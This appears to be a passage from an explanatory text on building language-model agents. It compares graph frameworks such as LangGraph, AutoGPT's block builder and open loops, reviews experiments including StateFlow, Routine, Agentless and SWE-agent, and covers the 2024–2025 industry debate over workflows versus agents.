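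The choice at a conditional edge may also be wrong. In this example, `next_step` is plain code that checks which tool the model requested, so if the code is correct, it will send every refund request to the clerk. But the model decides whether to request the refund. If it wrongly concludes that the parcel has arrived, the run will go from "model" to END, using only moves that the graph permits.

A model can request several tools in one reply. Suppose it requests the carrier's policy and then a refund, and `next_step` checks only the first request before sending the whole reply to "tools". If the refund function were still in that node, the node could issue the refund without approval. Moving the function out of the node prevents this, but the edge alone would not. For the same reason, the graph offers no protection if the "tools" node includes a general shell tool that can reach the payment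 service.

The current version of LangGraph also has features that make the drawn edges a less reliable guide to the possible moves. The mapping on a conditional edge is now optional. Without it, LangGraph treats whatever the function returns as the name of the next node. If the function just returns a name the model produced, the model can output "refund" and skip the clerk.

A node can also choose its successor by returning a `Command` object. This adds a route but leaves any normal edge from that node in place, so LangGraph may follow both. Suppose the programmer rewrites "approve" to use `Command` but forgets to delete an old normal edge from "approve" to "refund". When the clerk refuses, LangGraph will return to the model and also run the refund. LangChain warns against mixing the two methods.

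Much of this protection does not require a graph. In the six-line loop, a check before the line that runs tools could require the clerk's approval for refunds, and a line before the loop could do the lookup. LangChain shows how to call `interrupt()` inside a tool, so that the run pauses for approval whenever the model uses that tool. The ready-made agent loop in LangChain's later 1.0 release includes a similar approval step, which developers can use without defining a graph.

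LangGraph's main benefit for such a small system is saved state, which lets a run resume after a crash or wait a week for the clerk. The graph itself is more useful when a job has many stages with different tools and instructions, because the programmer would otherwise have to work out the permitted moves from complicated conditional code.

### The case for the middle

Chase made the general argument for such designs in Sequoia Capital's *LangChain’s Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents*, a 2024 podcast interview. He placed routers at one end of a spectrum and autonomous agents at the other, and said the best place to build was "in the middle". He said AutoGPT had been hugely popular, but its design did not really work because it was very general and unconstrained. Businesses, he said, wanted a specific job done according to their own rules, and for that they needed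 what he called a custom cognitive architecture, a flow of steps and model calls designed for one task.

Sequoia Capital's *"Goldilocks" Agents and the Power of Custom Cognitive Architectures*, an essay that accompanied the interview, gave the idea its popular name. Fixed chains were too rigid to benefit from what language models can do, and fully autonomous agents failed too often to be useful, so developers were settling on a "just right" amount of freedom in between.

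Sequoia, a venture capital firm, led LangChain's Series A funding round in early 2023, as Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, recounts in *LangChain*, a post on the firm's website. LangGraph was LangChain's tool for building in the middle of the spectrum, so the firm and the founder both had a financial interest in the argument.

Their evidence was thin. Chase pointed to products in use, including assistants that the search company Elastic had built with LangChain, but said he had no exact figures for their reliability. He also guessed that v0, a specialised tool from Vercel, was much more reliable than a general coding agent from Princeton that solved 12.5% of a set of GitHub issues. The two systems did different jobs, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of structure.

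Huang had quoted the Princeton figure alongside the 3.8% solved by a system that only retrieved relevant text before answering. That system followed a fixed sequence, and the agent that chose its own steps solved more than three times as many problems. This isn't a controlled comparison either, but it is some evidence against Chase's conclusion.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in their independent academic survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe a major practical shift towards "controllable orchestration", in which developers specify the permitted transitions and models make local decisions within them. They link this shift to easier debugging, checkpoints and human approval. Their survey is good evidence that the approach spread, but not that it made agents more successful.

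Even supporters of the middle approach agreed that it was hard to build. The Sequoia essay calls it the hardest type of agent for developers, because they must give an unpredictable model substantial control and also manage the overall flow. The six-line loop doesn't require them to plan that flow. In *LangGraph*, a Real Python tutorial, Hoffman assumes intermediate Python skills and recommends prior knowledge of LangChain; the site estimates a reading time of 58 minutes. The tutorial's example is a property company that sorts emails from safety inspectors, only some of which are urgent. Hoffman uses a graph because a LangChain chain can't branch on urgency, though an ordinary `if` statement between two chains could.

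LangChain makes a similar distinction in its package description, *langgraph 1.2.24*. It recommends LangGraph for "advanced needs", such as heavy customisation, and its other library for building an agent quickly.

Rigidity is a more serious objection, because better tutorials can't fix it. The shop's graph has a node for refunds but none for replacements. If a customer wants a replacement, the model can write a reply but can't send another parcel until a programmer adds a tool or a node. Changing a graph in use also takes care. If the shop renames the "approve" node while a request is waiting for a clerk, LangGraph will look for the old name when the clerk answers, and the run will fail.

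Pat Grady, the other Sequoia interviewer, asked whether these hand-built designs were only a stopgap until models improved. Chase partly agreed. If models became good enough at planning, he said, the best design might be a plain loop with all the rules in the prompt. He expected general techniques for planning and self-criticism to become part of the models. But he doubted the loop would become the best choice everywhere, because code can put two steps in order more cheaply and reliably than a model can. He also thought companies would keep their own procedures, which no general model would contain.

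His argument from reliability is sound for rules without exceptions, such as the clerk's approval, but weaker for rules that only usually apply. A customer who just wants the shop's opening hours doesn't need the forced lookup, and a better model would skip it. The Sequoia essay also tied its case to the models of the day, when the best systems scored 12% to 13% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults. As models improve, the argument will have to rest more on rules that must never be broken and less on the models' general weakness.

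### AutoGPT becomes a block builder

AutoGPT, which had made the open loop famous, also turned to explicit graphs. Richards announced the change in September 2024 in *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform*. Users of the 2023 program had entered a role and up to five goals, but on the platform they designed a workflow. Richards defined an agent as "essentially an automated workflow". An agent could be any automated flow, even one without a language model. He promised that "specific constraints" would make its execution reliable and predictable. AutoGPT's current documentation keeps the same definition.

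AutoGPT's *Agent Builder Guide* explains how a user builds an agent by placing blocks on a canvas and drawing lines between their input and output pins. Each block performs a single action, such as generating text or calling an outside service, and each pin is for a particular type of data. For the late parcel, an input block could receive the email, a text-generation block could extract the order number, another block could request the tracking record from the carrier, and a second text-generation block could write the reply for an output block to return.

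In LangGraph, an edge determines which node runs next, and all the nodes share one state. In AutoGPT's builder, a line carries data from one block to the next, so the drawing also shows what information each block receives. Users can't connect pins with incompatible types, which prevents some mistakes but doesn't catch a wrong value of the right type, such as an incorrect order number.

Each block also has an error pin. If the carrier's service is down, the block sends data out through that pin, and the user decides in advance whether the agent should report the failure or try something else. This helps with a weakness that AutoGPT's developers had described a year earlier, in which agents carried on after a failed action as if it had worked. The pin only responds to failures that the block detects, so it would not catch a text-generation block inventing a delivery date.

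Users can still type a goal in plain words after AutoGPT's move to blocks. AutoGPT's *AutoPilot* describes an assistant, now part of the platform, that runs agents on request and builds new ones from a user's description. New users of the hosted service see the assistant's screen when they sign in, according to AutoGPT's *Getting Started (Cloud)*. A user can have a model design the workflow, then open the result in the builder to inspect or change it. OpenAI is withdrawing Agent Builder, its own visual canvas for connecting steps, and OpenAI's *Node reference* gives the shutdown date as 30 November 2026.

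## Early experiments on fixed procedures against free agents, 2024–2025

In 2024 researchers began to test whether explicit structure made agents more successful, and several reported large gains. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the scores are outdated. The experimental designs still matter because the structured system usually differed from the free one in more than its structure.

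### A state machine for database questions

In *StateFlow*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used 1,034 questions that a system must answer by querying a database, such as a request for the name and grade of every high-school student. The model starts without a list of the database's tables. In one worked example in ReAct's prompt for this task, the agent guesses a table name, gets an error, lists the tables, looks up the columns of the right one and then writes a working query. Wu and colleagues thought it better to look at the tables first, so they coded that order as a state machine with six states.

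In Init, code lists the tables without calling the model. In Observe, the model looks up the columns of a table, here "highschooler". In Solve, it writes a query for the names and grades. If it misspells a column, the database returns an error and the program moves to Error, where the model is instructed to explore the tables again. A successful column lookup leads back to Solve, and a successful query leads to Verify. There the model checks the result against the question and either submits it, which leads to End, or tries another command.

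Wu and colleagues write the rule for these moves as δ: *S* × Γ\* → *S*, meaning that the current state (a member of *S*, the set of states) and the record of messages so far (Γ\*) together determine the next state. For the database task, δ is a few lines of code that look for error messages and check which kind of command has just succeeded. The model never specifies the next state, but the commands it writes influence the choice.

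They also built state machines for shell-command tasks and for ALFWorld, the text game about household chores. The table compares them with ReAct. Each cost is the total for one pass through all the tasks.

| Tasks | Model | ReAct | StateFlow | Cost, ReAct | Cost, StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, 1,034 | GPT-3.5 | 50.7% | 63.7% | $17.70 | $3.82 |
| Database, 1,034 | GPT-4 Turbo | 60.2% | 69.3% | $147 | $36 |
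| Shell, 200 | GPT-3.5 | 32.5% | 36.0% | $3.28 | $0.63 |
| Shell, 200 | GPT-4 Turbo | 31.5% | 39.0% | $20.40 | $5.02 |
| ALFWorld, 134 | GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | 83.3% | $6.60 | $2.60 |

The savings came mainly from shorter prompts. ReAct's database prompt contained four complete examples and was 2,043 tokens long, and the program sent it again with every call. StateFlow's longest instruction was 400 tokens. The savings would probably be smaller with a provider that caches the unchanged beginning of a prompt, because ReAct's examples never change.

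The gain in success is harder to explain. Wu and colleagues also rewrote ReAct's examples to follow the better order, without adding a state machine, but ReAct still scored below StateFlow with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. With GPT-3.5, the change raised the database score from 50.7% to 57.7%, just over half of StateFlow's gain. With GPT-4 Turbo, the rewritten prompt scored slightly lower than the original and 11 points lower than StateFlow.

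Besides enforcing an order, StateFlow gave the model separate instructions in each state and added an explicit check at the end. When Wu and colleagues removed the Verify state, the GPT-3.5 score fell by only 1.5 points. Removing Error lowered it by five points, and removing Observe lowered it by six, although the model could still look up columns from Solve. The Error state was especially useful for hard questions. Among correctly answered questions, 20% of the hardest had passed through it, compared with 9% of the easy ones.

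In ALFWorld, the code selected a path based on which of six types of chore it faced. To heat an apple and put it in the bin, the system planned, found and picked up the apple, heated it and put it down. It could not start heating until the game reported that the player had picked up the right object.

The state machine helped least where the model had to explore. Wu and colleagues sorted 21 failed games by final state and found that 15 had ended while the model was still looking for the object. It hallucinated objects, picked up the wrong one or went back and forth between two locations. Splitting this stage into separate states for finding and taking an object helped raise overall success to 88.8%.

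### A procedure in the prompt

*Routine* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later reported that a structured plan raised GPT-4o's accuracy at calling tools from 41.1% to 96.3%. The plan was an in-context procedure, written into the model's instructions for the model to follow without an outside program enforcing it. The result is therefore not strong evidence for workflows over free agents.

Zeng and colleagues tested a personnel assistant in a company with more than 8,000 employees, comparing the same model with and without the right plan in its prompt. The assistant had 25 tools, including ones for looking up data and checking permissions. Experts wrote seven plans, called Routines, one for each type of request. Each Routine listed four to seven steps, with a description and a tool name for each, and three of the seven contained branches.

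The experiment measured accuracy on single tool calls, not completed requests. It split 200 requests into 1,148 calls, about 5.7 per request, and gave the model the correct record of all earlier steps before each call, so a wrong call could not affect the next. If errors were independent, 96.3% accuracy per call would mean that about 80% of requests had no errors.

The reference answers also favoured models given a Routine, because GPT-4o had produced them while following the Routines. A model without one had to guess the company's own sequence, and the scoring would count a different but workable choice of tool as an error. Over 85% of errors without a Routine were in tool selection. Some of these would be real mistakes, since a model may skip a permission check if it hasn't been told the company requires one, but the scores don't separate these from workable alternatives.

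The experiment does show that models do better when they know a company's procedure. GPT-4o did just as well when the Routine described the steps without naming the tools, so it was not merely copying tool names. With a rough draft of the plan instead, it scored 71.2%. Training could also supply this knowledge. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, scored 32.6% without a Routine and 83.3% with one. After Zeng and colleagues trained it on 537 requests of the same kinds, it scored 90.2% with no Routine in the prompt.

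The 96.3% accuracy also depends on a person or program first choosing the right procedure. When the prompt contained the right Routine and one irrelevant one, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped to 76.6%. It rose to 88.6% with five Routines in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model may have begun to select one Routine instead of mixing steps from several. They give no cost figures for the calls.

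### Free exploration and fixed phases in software repair

Repairing software is a harder test for a fixed procedure, because the designer can't know in advance which part of a program is at fault. SWE-bench, the benchmark behind the figures that Chase and Huang discussed, gives a system a problem report from GitHub and the project's code. The system must submit a change to the code, called a patch, which succeeds if the project's tests then pass. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 problems.

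The Princeton agent in that discussion was SWE-agent, which Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built as an open loop in the style of ReAct. (Yang, Yue and He, who tested AutoGPT, are a different group.) The model can search the project, open files, edit lines and run tests in any order, and can repeat any of these steps. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18% of the Lite problems.

SWE-agent let the model choose the order of steps but controlled its tools closely. The file viewer showed at most 100 lines at a time, a search with more than 50 results returned only a suggestion to be more specific, and the editor discarded changes that broke the code's syntax. With an ordinary Linux shell in place of these tools, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% of the tasks. A search tool that displayed its results one by one was worse than no special search tool. The model tended to go through all the results, and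 it solved 12% of the tasks, compared with 15.7% without the tool.

In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether software repair needed an agent. They argued that models misused complicated tools, chose poor next steps over runs of 30 or 40 turns, and failed to recognise misleading information. Their system runs three phases in a fixed order, so the model never decides what happens next.

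One example problem concerns sqlfluff, a program that checks database queries for bad style. The task is to make one of its warnings name the particular function it has found. In the first phase, the model sees the project's file names and picks likely files, and a search by similarity of meaning adds others. The model then reads an outline of the top three files, chooses functions to inspect and marks the places to edit. It does this last step four times, producing four sets of places. In the repair phase, it writes ten patches for each set.

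To validate the 40 patches, the model writes tests intended to reproduce the fault, in this case by checking the wording of the warning. Code runs these tests on the unrepaired program, keeps those that reproduce the fault and selects the most common one. It then runs that test and the project's existing tests on the patches, and submits the patch that appears most often among those that pass.

The next table compares Agentless with two agents, SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover-v2. AutoCodeRover-v2 gives the model special commands for searching code. All three used GPT-4o. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that human developers checked. The cost per solved problem is the average cost per attempt divided by the success rate.

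| System | Lite, 300 problems | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved problem | Verified, 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 96 (32.0%) | $0.70 | $2.19 | 194 (38.8%) |
| SWE-agent | 55 (18.3%) | $2.53 | $13.80 | 116 (23.2%) |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | 92 (30.7%) | – | – | 192 (38.4%) |

Agentless solved far more problems than SWE-agent at about a sixth of the cost per repair. Yang and colleagues give a lower cost for SWE-agent, $1.67 with GPT-4 Turbo, but they average only over the problems it solved. Agentless beat AutoCodeRover-v2 by four problems on Lite and two on Verified, a lead too small to be strong evidence about the merits of fixed phases. A commercial agent called MentatBot, also using GPT-4o, solved 114 Lite problems. The results are good evidence that a simple pipeline could compete with many agents of the time, but not that freedom itself made agents fail.

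Agentless also had 40 patches to choose from, while SWE-agent submitted the result of a single run. When Xia and colleagues selected patches by majority vote alone, Agentless solved 77 problems. Using the project's existing tests raised this to 81, and adding newly written tests raised it to 96, even though the new tests were often wrong. Of the 213 that reproduced the reported fault, only 94 passed with the developers' actual repair. An open loop could use the same method by running several times and testing the results.

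The fixed order was a disadvantage when the location of the fault was unclear. The leading commercial agents did about as well as Agentless when the report contained some clue to the location, and better when it contained none. Agentless's first step included the correct files for 81.7% of problems, but the outline step retained the right places for only 58.3%. If a repair fails validation, Agentless cannot go back and search elsewhere, as a developer can.

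### The open loop overtakes the pipeline

OpenAI used Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and its o1 models, so for a time the pipeline was a standard way to measure models. But agents using other models already scored higher. The comparison by Xia and colleagues includes a closed system, listed only as "Tools", that solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SWE-agent's score rose from 23.2% to 33.6% when it used a version of that model instead of GPT-4o.

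The clearest reversal came in July 2025, when the SWE-bench website announced that mini-SWE-agent, an agent written in 100 lines of Python, had solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4. The team behind SWE-bench and SWE-agent wrote this much smaller program, which lets the model run shell commands in an open loop. According to the package description, *mini-swe-agent*, the figure of about 100 lines excludes the code for running the agent. The description also reports a later score of 74% with Gemini 3 Pro.

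This design is close to the plain-shell agent that had solved only 11% of Lite with GPT-4 Turbo a year earlier. The switch from Lite to Verified explains little of the improvement, since SWE-agent with GPT-4 scored 18% on Lite and 22.4% on Verified. Better models most likely explain it. Xia and colleagues' objections to agents were also mostly about what models could not yet do, such as choosing sensible steps and noticing bad information.

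However, the two headline scores compare GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in Agentless's three-phase pipeline with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, in a loop. Claude Sonnet 4 might also have done much better than GPT-4o in the pipeline. The scores show that a strong model no longer needed a fixed sequence to repair most of these faults, but not whether a fixed sequence would have helped or hindered it. SWE-bench's default table for Verified doesn't settle this either, because every model in it runs in mini-SWE-agent, which makes the models easier to compare but leaves other designs untested.

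### Faults in the benchmark

The software scores depend on the quality of the problems. Xia and colleagues read all 300 Lite problems and found that 4.3% of the reports contained the exact solution, 10% lacked necessary information and 5% suggested a misleading solution. For example, a report might omit the exact wording of an error message that the test required, so a correct repair with different wording would fail. They removed these problems and recalculated the scores on the remaining 249. Agentless solved 33.7% of them and SWE-agent with GPT-4o solved 18.1%, so the flawed problems do not explain the gap between the two systems.

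SWE-bench Verified was supposed to avoid such flaws. Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard for a smaller version of the set, describes every task as reviewed by software engineers and found "non-problematic". OpenAI, which had created Verified, stopped using it in February 2026 after an audit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that the audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

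Bad tests and prior exposure to the solutions should have affected Agentless and SWE-agent in roughly similar ways, because both ran the same model on the same problems. Comparisons between models from different years are less reliable, because a newer model may have seen more of the solutions. This could explain some of the rise from 38.8% to 65%, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since developers went on to use open loops widely for coding.

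### Known tasks and weaker models

StateFlow, Routine and Agentless all relied on prior knowledge of the tasks. StateFlow derived the states for its database task from an example of a successful run. Experts wrote the Routines for seven known types of request, and the test used requests of the same types. Agentless assumed that every problem required finding a place in the code and changing it. None of the experiments tested a system on a task outside its intended range, so they could not show whether the fixed procedures would limit a system on such tasks.

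With GPT-3.5, StateFlow solved only seven more of the 200 shell tasks than ReAct did. Some of these tasks combined two requests, such as finding certain files and changing a setting, while StateFlow's procedure was simply to solve and then verify. Wu and colleagues thought that separate states for the two requests would help. Someone would first have to notice the mismatch and redesign the state machine, and the reported costs, which cover only model calls, exclude that work.

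It is less certain that the gains came from the weakness of the models. StateFlow's lead over ReAct fell from 13 points with GPT-3.5 to 9 with GPT-4 Turbo on the database questions, but grew from 3.5 to 7.5 on the shell tasks. Even GPT-4 Turbo was far behind the models of 2025, so any trend could have changed later. To separate the value of an enforced order from the value of knowing the procedure, an experiment would have to give a strong model the same procedure once in code and once in its prompt. Researchers ran such tests in 2026.

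## The dispute over workflows, agents and frameworks, 2024–2025

While researchers compared pipelines with loops, the companies that sold models and frameworks gave developers conflicting advice. Between December 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and LangChain each published guidance on how much of a system a programmer should fix in advance and whether a framework helps. None offered a controlled comparison. They also used "control" loosely, sometimes for limits on the model's next step and sometimes for a programmer's ability to see and change the code, so part of the dispute was about convenience.

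### Anthropic's case for starting small

Anthropic published *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, on 19 December 2024, after a year of working with dozens of teams. Despite the title, most of it concerns workflows, systems in which code sets the path. It describes five patterns, all built from model calls that may have search, tools and memory attached. The shop examples below are illustrations.

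| Pattern | How it works | In the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt chaining | Each call works on the output of the one before, and code can check the result in between | One call extracts the order number, code confirms that the order exists, and another call writes the reply |
| Routing | A model or an ordinary classifier sorts the input, and code starts the matching step | Refund requests and technical questions go to different prompts |
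| Parallelization | Several calls run at once, on separate parts of a job or on the same job, and code combines the results | One call answers the customer while another screens the email for abuse |
| Orchestrator-workers | One call divides the job, other calls do the parts, and the first combines their work | An email about three orders leads to three separate investigations |
| Evaluator-optimizer | One call drafts, another criticises, and the two repeat | A second call compares the reply with the tracking record and sends back corrections |

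The orchestrator-workers pattern blurs the line between workflows and agents. Code fixes the sequence of dividing, delegating and combining work, but the model determines the subtasks. On Chase's scale, only the autonomous agent determines which steps exist. BabyAGI's task-creation call served a similar function, and few people would have called BabyAGI a workflow.

Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest design that works, which may be a single model call with some retrieved text and a few examples, and to add steps only when doing so demonstrably improves the results. Agents cost more and their errors can compound, so Anthropic recommends testing them extensively in a sandbox. It considers customer support and coding especially promising for agents, partly because success in both is measurable. A coding agent, for example, can run tests and use the results to correct its work.

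The post's most specific evidence concerns tools. While building an agent for SWE-bench, Anthropic's engineers spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. The model made mistakes with relative file paths after moving to another folder, so the engineers changed the tool to require full paths, and the mistakes stopped. SWE-agent had shown something similar with its file viewer and editor. In both cases the model still chose its own steps, but the designers made mistakes harder to make.

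The original version of Anthropic's post named LangGraph, Amazon Bedrock's agent framework, and two visual tools, Rivet and Vellum. Anthropic acknowledged that frameworks make it easy to start, but objected that they often add layers that hide the prompts and responses, which makes faults harder to find. It also said they make it tempting to build something more complicated than necessary. It suggested calling a model provider's interface directly, since many of the patterns take only a few lines of code. It advised developers who do use a framework to understand the underlying code, because wrong assumptions about it were a common cause of customers' errors.

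These objections concern the programmer's work. A hidden prompt makes a system harder to repair, but it doesn't give the model more choices or permissions. The evidence is also not strong. Anthropic reports that its most successful customers were not using complex frameworks, but it doesn't say how many customers were using them or how it judged success. Skilled teams may prefer to write their own code, or the successful teams may have had easier tasks.

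Anthropic sells access to its models, and a developer who calls them directly has no intermediary that might make it easier to switch to a competitor. Anthropic's advice to try a single call first is more credible because it goes against the company's interest in selling more calls.

### OpenAI's objection to drawing the graph first

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (April 2025) defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". It uses "workflow" for the steps needed to reach a user's goal, whoever chooses them, so an agent carries out a workflow. Anthropic calls a system that directs itself an agent instead of a workflow. Some apparent disagreements between the two companies come from this difference in wording.

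They largely agree on whether to build an agent. OpenAI recommends agents for jobs that involve judgement, unwieldy sets of rules or a lot of free text, and says that otherwise "a deterministic solution may suffice". It recommends starting with one agent, though a developer might split the work among several if the prompt fills up with conditional instructions or the model keeps choosing the wrong tool. Overlap between tools matters more than their number. Some systems managed more than 15 distinct tools, while others struggled with fewer than 10 similar ones.

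The dispute began when OpenAI criticised frameworks that make developers define every branch, loop and condition in advance, as a graph. In a short box headed "Declarative vs non-declarative graphs", it wrote that such graphs are visually clear but quickly become cumbersome as workflows grow more dynamic and complex, and often require a specialised language. OpenAI recommended its own Agents SDK, a code library, as more flexible and "code-first".

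The box is partly an advertisement. The guide's code examples use OpenAI's Agents SDK throughout, and OpenAI ends the guide by offering to help companies deploy agents.

### One task in three styles

A small task makes the terms easier to judge. Suppose the shop wants one model call to draft a reply about the late parcel and a second to check the draft against the tracking record. If the second call finds mistakes, the first runs again to produce a new draft. Only a draft that passes may go to the customer.

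In a declarative style, the programmer describes the structure and leaves another program to run it. With LangGraph, once the shared state is defined, the description looks like this:

```
graph.add_node("draft", draft)
graph.add_node("check", check)
graph.add_node("send", send)
graph.add_edge(START, "draft")
graph.add_edge("draft", "check")
graph.add_conditional_edges("check", verdict,
                            {"wrong": "draft", "right": "send"})
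graph.add_edge("send", END)
```

In an imperative style, the programmer writes the instructions in the order in which the computer should carry them out:

```
mistakes = None
while True:
    reply = draft(email, mistakes)
    mistakes = check(reply, tracking)
    if not mistakes: break
send(reply)
```

The four statements that add edges in the first program can come in any order, but swapping two lines of the second would break it. The two programs still allow the same sequences of steps. In both, the checking call influences whether the shop sends or redrafts the reply, and no reply can go out unchecked.

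An abstraction is code that hides details behind something simpler to use. Most agent frameworks offer a ready-made agent of this kind, which takes a model, instructions and tools, and contains the loop that runs them. In the style of OpenAI's Agents SDK, the task becomes:

```
agent = Agent(
    name="Parcel agent",
    instructions="Draft a reply. Check it with check_reply and "
                 "correct any mistakes. Then send it.",
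    tools=[check_reply, send_reply],
)
await Runner.run(agent, email)
```

This version is short and easy to read, but it no longer enforces the order of the steps. The order is given only in the instructions, so the model can call `send_reply` without checking anything.

| | Graph | Written-out loop | Ready-made agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the check runs? | Programmer | Programmer | Model |
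| Can an unchecked reply go out? | No | No | Yes |
| Where is the loop? | In the edges | In the program | Inside the library |
| What must the programmer learn? | Nodes, edges and state | Nothing beyond ordinary Python | The library's agent and its settings |

In the third version, the programmer could restore the guarantee without a graph by making `send_reply` reject any text that has not passed the check.

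OpenAI's box treats two decisions as one. Replacing the graph with the written-out loop affects the programmer's convenience, while replacing either of them with the ready-made agent gives the model a choice it did not have before. OpenAI's claim that developers need not define the whole graph in advance is true in the important sense only if the model chooses the steps, because a programmer who writes an `if` statement must also foresee the branch.

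The Agents SDK also relies on declarations. In one of OpenAI's own examples, a "triage" agent receives a question about a delivery and can hand it to one of three other agents, for technical support, sales or orders. The programmer lists those three as the permitted handoffs. This list serves the same function as a conditional edge, and OpenAI notes in its guide that such systems can be modelled as graphs.

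The complaint about cumbersome graphs is partly right. The shop's refund graph in the LangGraph section already allowed nine moves and still had no way to arrange a replacement. Once a job has dozens of exceptions, drawing them all is tedious and makes the graph hard to read. But a programmer can keep the graph small by leaving some of those exceptions to a model inside one node.

### Chase's reply

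Chase (2025) answered OpenAI on 20 April in *How to think about agent frameworks*. He wrote that the box had at first made him angry, and he went through it almost phrase by phrase. His main criticism was that OpenAI had confused declarative code with workflows, and non-declarative code with agents. The three versions of the parcel task support this criticism.

Chase is less convincing when he describes the Agents SDK as just an abstraction, neither declarative nor imperative. A call that lists an agent's instructions and tools and leaves the library to run it is declarative in the ordinary sense of the word. The SDK also allows imperative programs, because a developer can run one agent, test its answer with an `if` statement and then run another. He claims that the SDK can do only 10% of what LangGraph can, but he gives no count to support the figure.

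Chase calls LangGraph only partly declarative, because its nodes contain ordinary code. LangGraph also has a Functional API for people who would rather write something like the `while` loop above. The programmer marks the main function as an entry point and pieces of work as tasks, and LangGraph can then save progress and pause for human input without the programmer having to define a graph. According to LangChain's *Choosing between Graph and Functional APIs*, both interfaces use the same runtime, and one application can combine them. LangChain now recommends the Graph API for new agents and the Functional API mainly for wrapping existing code.

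#### The argument from context

The more original part of Chase's reply is about context, the text that reaches the model. He thinks a model fails either because it isn't good enough or because it received the wrong context, and in his experience the second is very often the cause. The instructions may be too short, a tool may be poorly described, or a result may arrive in a format that is hard to use. For Chase, the hard part of building a reliable system is getting the right context to the model at each step, and a framework that hides the context makes this more difficult.

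The shop's ready-made agent shows what he means. The programmer wrote the instructions and the tool descriptions, but the library assembles each prompt. When one agent hands a conversation to another, the Agents SDK passes on the latest state of the conversation. If the shop wants its orders agent to receive only the order number and the tracking record, the programmer has to find out whether and how the library allows it. In the written-out loop, the programmer chooses what text to pass to the next call.

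Chase admits that LangChain made this mistake first, with the ready-made agent in its original library. He says such agents tend to acquire more and more settings until nobody can tell what the model receives without reading the source code.

His diagnosis is plausible, but his evidence for it is weak. He cites a LangChain survey in which agent builders named performance quality as their biggest obstacle. That shows the systems often worked badly but doesn't show why. The Routine and StateFlow experiments support him somewhat better, since both changed what the model read, but neither changed the context alone.

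Even if he is right, his argument counts against any code that hides the prompt rather than for LangGraph in particular. A programmer can keep the prompt visible by writing six lines of Python without a framework. Chase accepts that developers who need few of a framework's features, or want to build them themselves, may not need one. He recommends a framework for saved conversations, human approval, recovery from crashes and tools for inspecting what happened. He also recommends LangSmith, LangChain's own product for inspecting and debugging agents, as "best in class" for the problem he calls the hardest.

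Context is hard to classify as either control or convenience. A programmer who chooses what the model reads can influence every decision it makes, so context is more than a convenience. But this influence does not restrict what the model can do, and a model that has read the relevant refund policy can still request the wrong refund.

#### Mixed systems

Chase also says that nearly all the systems LangChain sees in production combine workflows and agents, and he suggests replacing each model call in the diagrams in Anthropic's post with an agent. The shop's refund graph already combined the two, since the lookup and approval were fixed and the model chose the steps in between.

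This is the strongest argument in the exchange about control of the model, because it lets a designer decide how much control to impose on each part of a job separately. Anthropic, on the other side, gives it some support by describing its own patterns as pieces that developers can combine. What LangChain's customers build is weaker evidence for what works best, because they chose a company that sells tools for workflows and are presumably more likely than most developers to want them.

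### Better models and hand-built structure

Latent Space's *In the Matter of OpenAI vs LangGraph*, a commentary from a newsletter and podcast for AI engineers, recasts the dispute as "Big Model" against "Big Workflows". People who work closely with a large laboratory have seen a new model make hundreds of hours of hand-tuned workflow obsolete overnight. The commentary likens this to the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. It also reports the AI researcher Hyung Won Chung's version of the idea, that added structure helps in the short term but loses as models scale up.

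The main example is Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports with little workflow around the model. Chase draws a narrower conclusion from the same product. He attributes its success to training on that specific task, and expects a plain loop to be enough when the model has been trained on plenty of similar work. Coding meets this condition because the large laboratories train their models on it. He bets that most business tasks do not, since Airbnb, Klarna and Rakuten each handle customer support differently.

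A product's success cannot show which of these explanations is right. If Chase is right, a better general model running in a loop would still struggle with one company's unusual procedures, and the company would need either a workflow or a model of its own. In April 2025 he doubted that anyone but the large laboratories could train such a model. Zeng and colleagues later trained a small model on one company's procedures, which gives some reason to question his view, though they tested it only on single calls and known types of request.

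Latent Space also gives a counterexample to the idea that better models always make workflows obsolete. AlphaCodium, a code-writing workflow released in January 2024, remained useful after OpenAI released o1 later that year. Better models therefore seem to make only some workflows obsolete, and the commentary gives no way to predict which ones.

The commentary calls Chase's reply remarkably balanced for someone with "obvious skin in the game", and agrees with him that developers will want both designs. Its author also stood to gain from a lively dispute, since the same post promoted a conference for AI engineers and offered to stage such debates.

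### OpenAI builds a canvas

Less than six months after the guide, OpenAI released Agent Builder, a visual canvas on which users draw workflows as graphs by dragging, dropping and connecting nodes. *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), dated 6 October, announced the tool and showed a customer-service system as an example. The system checks an incoming message for attempts to manipulate the model, and an agent then classifies it. An if/else node sends the message to an agent for returns, customer retention or general information, and a final check looks for invented facts.

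In April, OpenAI had warned that graphs become cumbersome as workflows grow more complex. In October, it recommended a canvas because, as workflows grow more complex, developers "need clearer visibility into how they work". OpenAI had also criticised specialised languages in its April guide, but Agent Builder uses one, Common Expression Language, in which OpenAI says users write the conditions for branches and loops.

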